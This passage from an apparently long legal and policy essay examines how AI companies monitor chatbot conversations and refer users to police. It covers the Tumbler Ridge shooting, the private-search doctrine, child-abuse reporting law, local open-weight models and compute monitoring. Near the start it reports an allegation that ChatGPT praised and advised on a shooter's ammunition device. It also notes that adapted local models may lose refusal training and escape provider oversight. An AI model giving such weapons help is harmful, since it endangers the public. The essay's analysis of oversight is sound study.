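OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures may help show that the chatbot did not encourage her, although CP24 says the magazine *Mother Jones*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she made and advised her on improving it. The refusals are also strong evidence of poor oversight, because a refusal stops one answer but doesn't alert anybody that the same person keeps asking.

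OpenAI's monitoring identified the right person in time, but in hindsight its reviewers made the wrong decision about the evidence they had. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has not said how many other accounts it banned for violent content that month, so outsiders can't tell whether hers stood out. Nobody knows whether a police visit would have prevented the attack eight months later.

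If she had used only a local model, OpenAI would have had no warning to misjudge. Police could still have searched her computer after the shooting, but the families would have no company record to rely on. OpenAI's own monitoring is the main evidence that it knew about the danger, so a company that monitored less carefully would, awkwardly, be less exposed to such lawsuits.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

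Under the private search doctrine, the police can look without a warrant at what OpenAI found in a user's chats, but they can't look any further. The rule comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube, put them back and called federal drug agents. An agent took the bags out again and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that repeating the employees' search did not invade privacy any further than they already had, since the agent was virtually certain to find nothing else of significance. The chemical test was also lawful, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

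Automated scanning makes it harder to say how much the company searched. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email and sent the whole email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened it and all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that NCMEC was a government body, or at least acted as the government's agent, and that its analyst had gone beyond AOL's search. Ackerman still eventually lost because of the good-faith exception.

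The Ninth Circuit went further in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched four images to known abuse material, but no employee opened them before an investigator did. The court held that the investigator needed a warrant because Google had learned only that the files matched images an employee had once labelled. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already reached the opposite result in similar cases, treating a hash match as reliable enough to substitute for a person viewing the file.

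For chatbots, this makes human review useful to prosecutors as well as to users. If an OpenAI employee has read a threatening conversation, an officer who reads the same conversation is repeating a private search, but reading the rest of the account is a new search. Reports from Anthropic's classifier for new abuse images are easier to challenge than hash matches, unless an employee checks them first. A hash match at least means that somebody has seen the same picture before, while a classifier only estimates that an uncatalogued image is illegal. That estimate is far less certain than the near-certainty in *Jacobsen*.

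Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible and preserve the reported content for a year. The law does not require providers to search for such material. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeat offence. OpenAI says that its reports may identify the user and include the illegal content, and that NCMEC reviews them before sending them to the police. The number of reports can exceed the number of offenders because the company may report one user or one image several times.

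The reporting law uses the Stored Communications Act's definition of a provider. If judges rely on Corley's remark and hold that the Act does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI could argue that it has no legal duty to report abuse images either. OpenAI would surely keep reporting them, but a less careful company might not.

Congress had a practical reason for leaving the searching voluntary, since a search required by law can count as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed them to test in some other situations. The Supreme Court held that even the optional tests were government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles, made clear that it wanted the testing done and claimed a right to the results. The Court still upheld the tests,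 without requiring warrants, as reasonable for railway safety. A law ordering OpenAI to scan every conversation for evidence of crime would be far harder to defend, because its purpose would be ordinary law enforcement and nearly all the people it affected would be innocent.

OpenAI may read millions of conversations for its own reasons and hand the worst to the police, who can use them. But if Congress required the same scanning, a defendant could argue that every scan was an unconstitutional search and ask the court to exclude the resulting evidence. A duty to report threats that staff have already found would carry less risk, because it would follow the model of section 2258A. However, it would also give companies a reason not to look, and a provider of confidential inference, which cannot read its users' prompts, would never have anything to report.

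Informal pressure is harder to classify. Lower courts commonly ask whether the government knew of and went along with the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for searching. If American officials threatened OpenAI with legislation, as the Canadian ministers did, defence lawyers would argue that the company was acting for the government when it made its next referral. They would probably lose, because the company also has its own reasons to search, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity.

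### What remains when the model runs at home

When someone runs a model locally, the controls that a hosting company operates during use no longer apply, but most controls that work before the download or outside the conversation still do.

| Control | With a hosted system | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and human review | The company can check any conversation it can read | None |
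| Bans | The company can close an account, though the user may open another | Nobody can withdraw a file the user already has |
| Referral to police | The company can report a threat before anyone acts on it | Only people around the user can |
| Incident and misuse reports | The company can describe what it saw | Investigators and victims must reconstruct it |
| Training the model to refuse | The company can update it for everyone | The original file keeps it, but adapted versions may not |
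| Rules for publishers and hosts | Apply to the company | Apply when someone publishes or distributes the model |
| Search warrants | To the company or for the device | For the device |
| Detecting the harm itself | Unchanged | Unchanged |

OpenAI (2025) sorts its safeguards by stage, from design through testing before release to monitoring afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can apply the safeguards that come before release. It can also withhold a dangerous model, which matters more than any later rule because copies stay in circulation after a site such as Hugging Face removes the original. In the foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), leaders of a task force of attorneys general welcomed "layered defenses" that combine detection, refusals and human oversight, but only the refusals remain when a model runs locally.

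Rules for model publishers can address some of the misuse that providers can no longer monitor. Britain's offence of supplying an image generator made for child abuse applies to both the publisher and the downloader. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But when a model runs on users' own computers, its developer will learn of an incident only if someone reports it.

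Companies that host open-weight models for others still receive the prompts and can scan them much as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a tool for detecting child abuse material, released in November 2026 along with guidance for developers. Tools like this could help small hosts that can't afford to build their own.

A crime usually leaves evidence outside the AI conversation. Anderegg used a local model, but his Instagram messages exposed him. Covert propaganda also has to appear in public to work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company's investigators started from AI-generated social media posts and traced them to a much larger operation, with a supposed think tank and a website full of copied academic work. Outside researchers could have found much of that without seeing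 any prompts. This kind of detection works badly for a crime like the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where the first public sign may be the attack.

### Monitoring computing power instead

Some governments have considered monitoring the computing power used for AI instead of users' conversations. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, and a few companies rent out much of it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the monitoring provisions.

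*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, distinguishes usage measurements from content. The government can probably demand to know how much processing power a customer used and for how long, much as it could demand the dialled numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. In its proposal, Commerce went further and asked whether a model *could* help an attacker. A cloud company cannot tell that from usage measurements, so it might have to inspect the customer's data or the model itself.

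Lu raises two constitutional objections to that kind of inspection. First, customers who encrypt their data have taken active steps to keep it private. Second, a company that inspects them only because the law requires it may be acting as the government's agent. This agency problem is worse for cloud companies than for OpenAI, because OpenAI has its own reasons to look for abuse, while Amazon and Microsoft sell customers the ability to keep their own encryption keys and shut the operator out. *Chatrie*, decided after Lu wrote, strengthens the privacy argument.

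The second, more speculative objection is that forcing a company to write decryption software would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Apple made a similar argument in its 2016 dispute with the FBI, which ended before a court ruled on the argument.

Even a perfectly lawful system would miss nearly all local use, because the amounts of computing are so different. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. If a model with 35 billion parameters uses all of them to write a 1,000-token answer, it performs about

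2 × 35 billion × 1,000 = 7 × 10¹³ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is about 140 billion times the roughly 7 × 10¹³ operations used in running the local model. Fine-tuning the same model on a million tokens takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is almost 50 million times below the threshold. A monitoring system that could detect either activity would have to cover every gaming computer in the country.

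A government could use compute monitoring to learn who is training the next large open-weight model, in time to ask about its safety before release. Monitoring might also identify someone who rents a cloud machine to run such a model privately. It cannot replace reading conversations, and Lu does not claim that it can.

### The dispute over privacy and oversight

People who put privacy first see the scanning itself as the harm. EFF compares chat logs to handwritten diaries and gives examples of prompts that nobody should have to justify to an official, such as how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. It argues that people will stop using AI to learn and seek help if they think the authorities may be reading. Those who most need help may be the first to stop. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts could benefit from talking to a chatbot that will urge them to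 see a doctor, but has reason to keep quiet if it might also alert the police. The Swiss and Wikipedia studies suggest that such effects are real but small, though neither looked at people in crisis.

Private monitoring also lacks most of the protections that come with a warrant. No judge decides whether the suspicion is strong enough, and the user may never learn that a stranger has read the conversation. Mistakes are certain at this scale. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months. Those users only lost their accounts temporarily, but a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to somebody's door or, as the Brazilian case shows, lead to weeks in custody before a trial. Once a company has a routine for reporting users to foreign police, governments that consider dissent a threat will also make requests. On this view, local models let ordinary people recover the privacy they used to have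 when they wrote in a notebook.

People who put safety first can point to Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died and OpenAI had a warning that the police apparently did not. The obvious lesson is to act on such warnings more often. A notebook is also a poor comparison for a capable model, which can explain, correct and encourage. The company running the model is often the only other party able to notice that something has gone wrong. When Anthropic discovers a new kind of attack, it can change its defences for every user and warn other companies, but existing copies of a model file all stay the same after someone finds a dangerous use for it. The people most likely to move to local models for secrecy will include those others have most reason to worry about.

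Anthropic's misuse report suggests that this last danger has not fully arrived. Spies and extortionists kept using Claude in 2026, although Anthropic was looking for them and open-weight models were free. Presumably they thought Claude's abilities were worth the risk. This evidence is limited because Anthropic can see only the criminals who chose Claude. Claude will also become less attractive to criminals as local models improve, particularly for crimes that don't require the best model available, and Van Rootselaar's conversations probably didn't require it.

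Neither side has a good answer to the other's strongest argument, but they disagree less about practical steps than their rhetoric suggests. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes a wider duty to report users after Tumbler Ridge and wants companies to be more open about what they do. People who want more referrals should also want that openness, because a flood of poor referrals would waste the time of the officers who check them. EFF asks companies to store less, fight bulk demands in court and publish the number of government requests they receive. Of these, only storing less would make threats much harder to spot.

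In the United States, allowing companies to monitor conversations and refer users to the police seems more defensible than requiring them to scan, partly because courts might strike down a scanning requirement. But this arrangement relies heavily on the judgment of companies that publish little about how good that judgment is. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, and nothing it has announced would show how many referrals led the police to people who were never going to hurt anyone.
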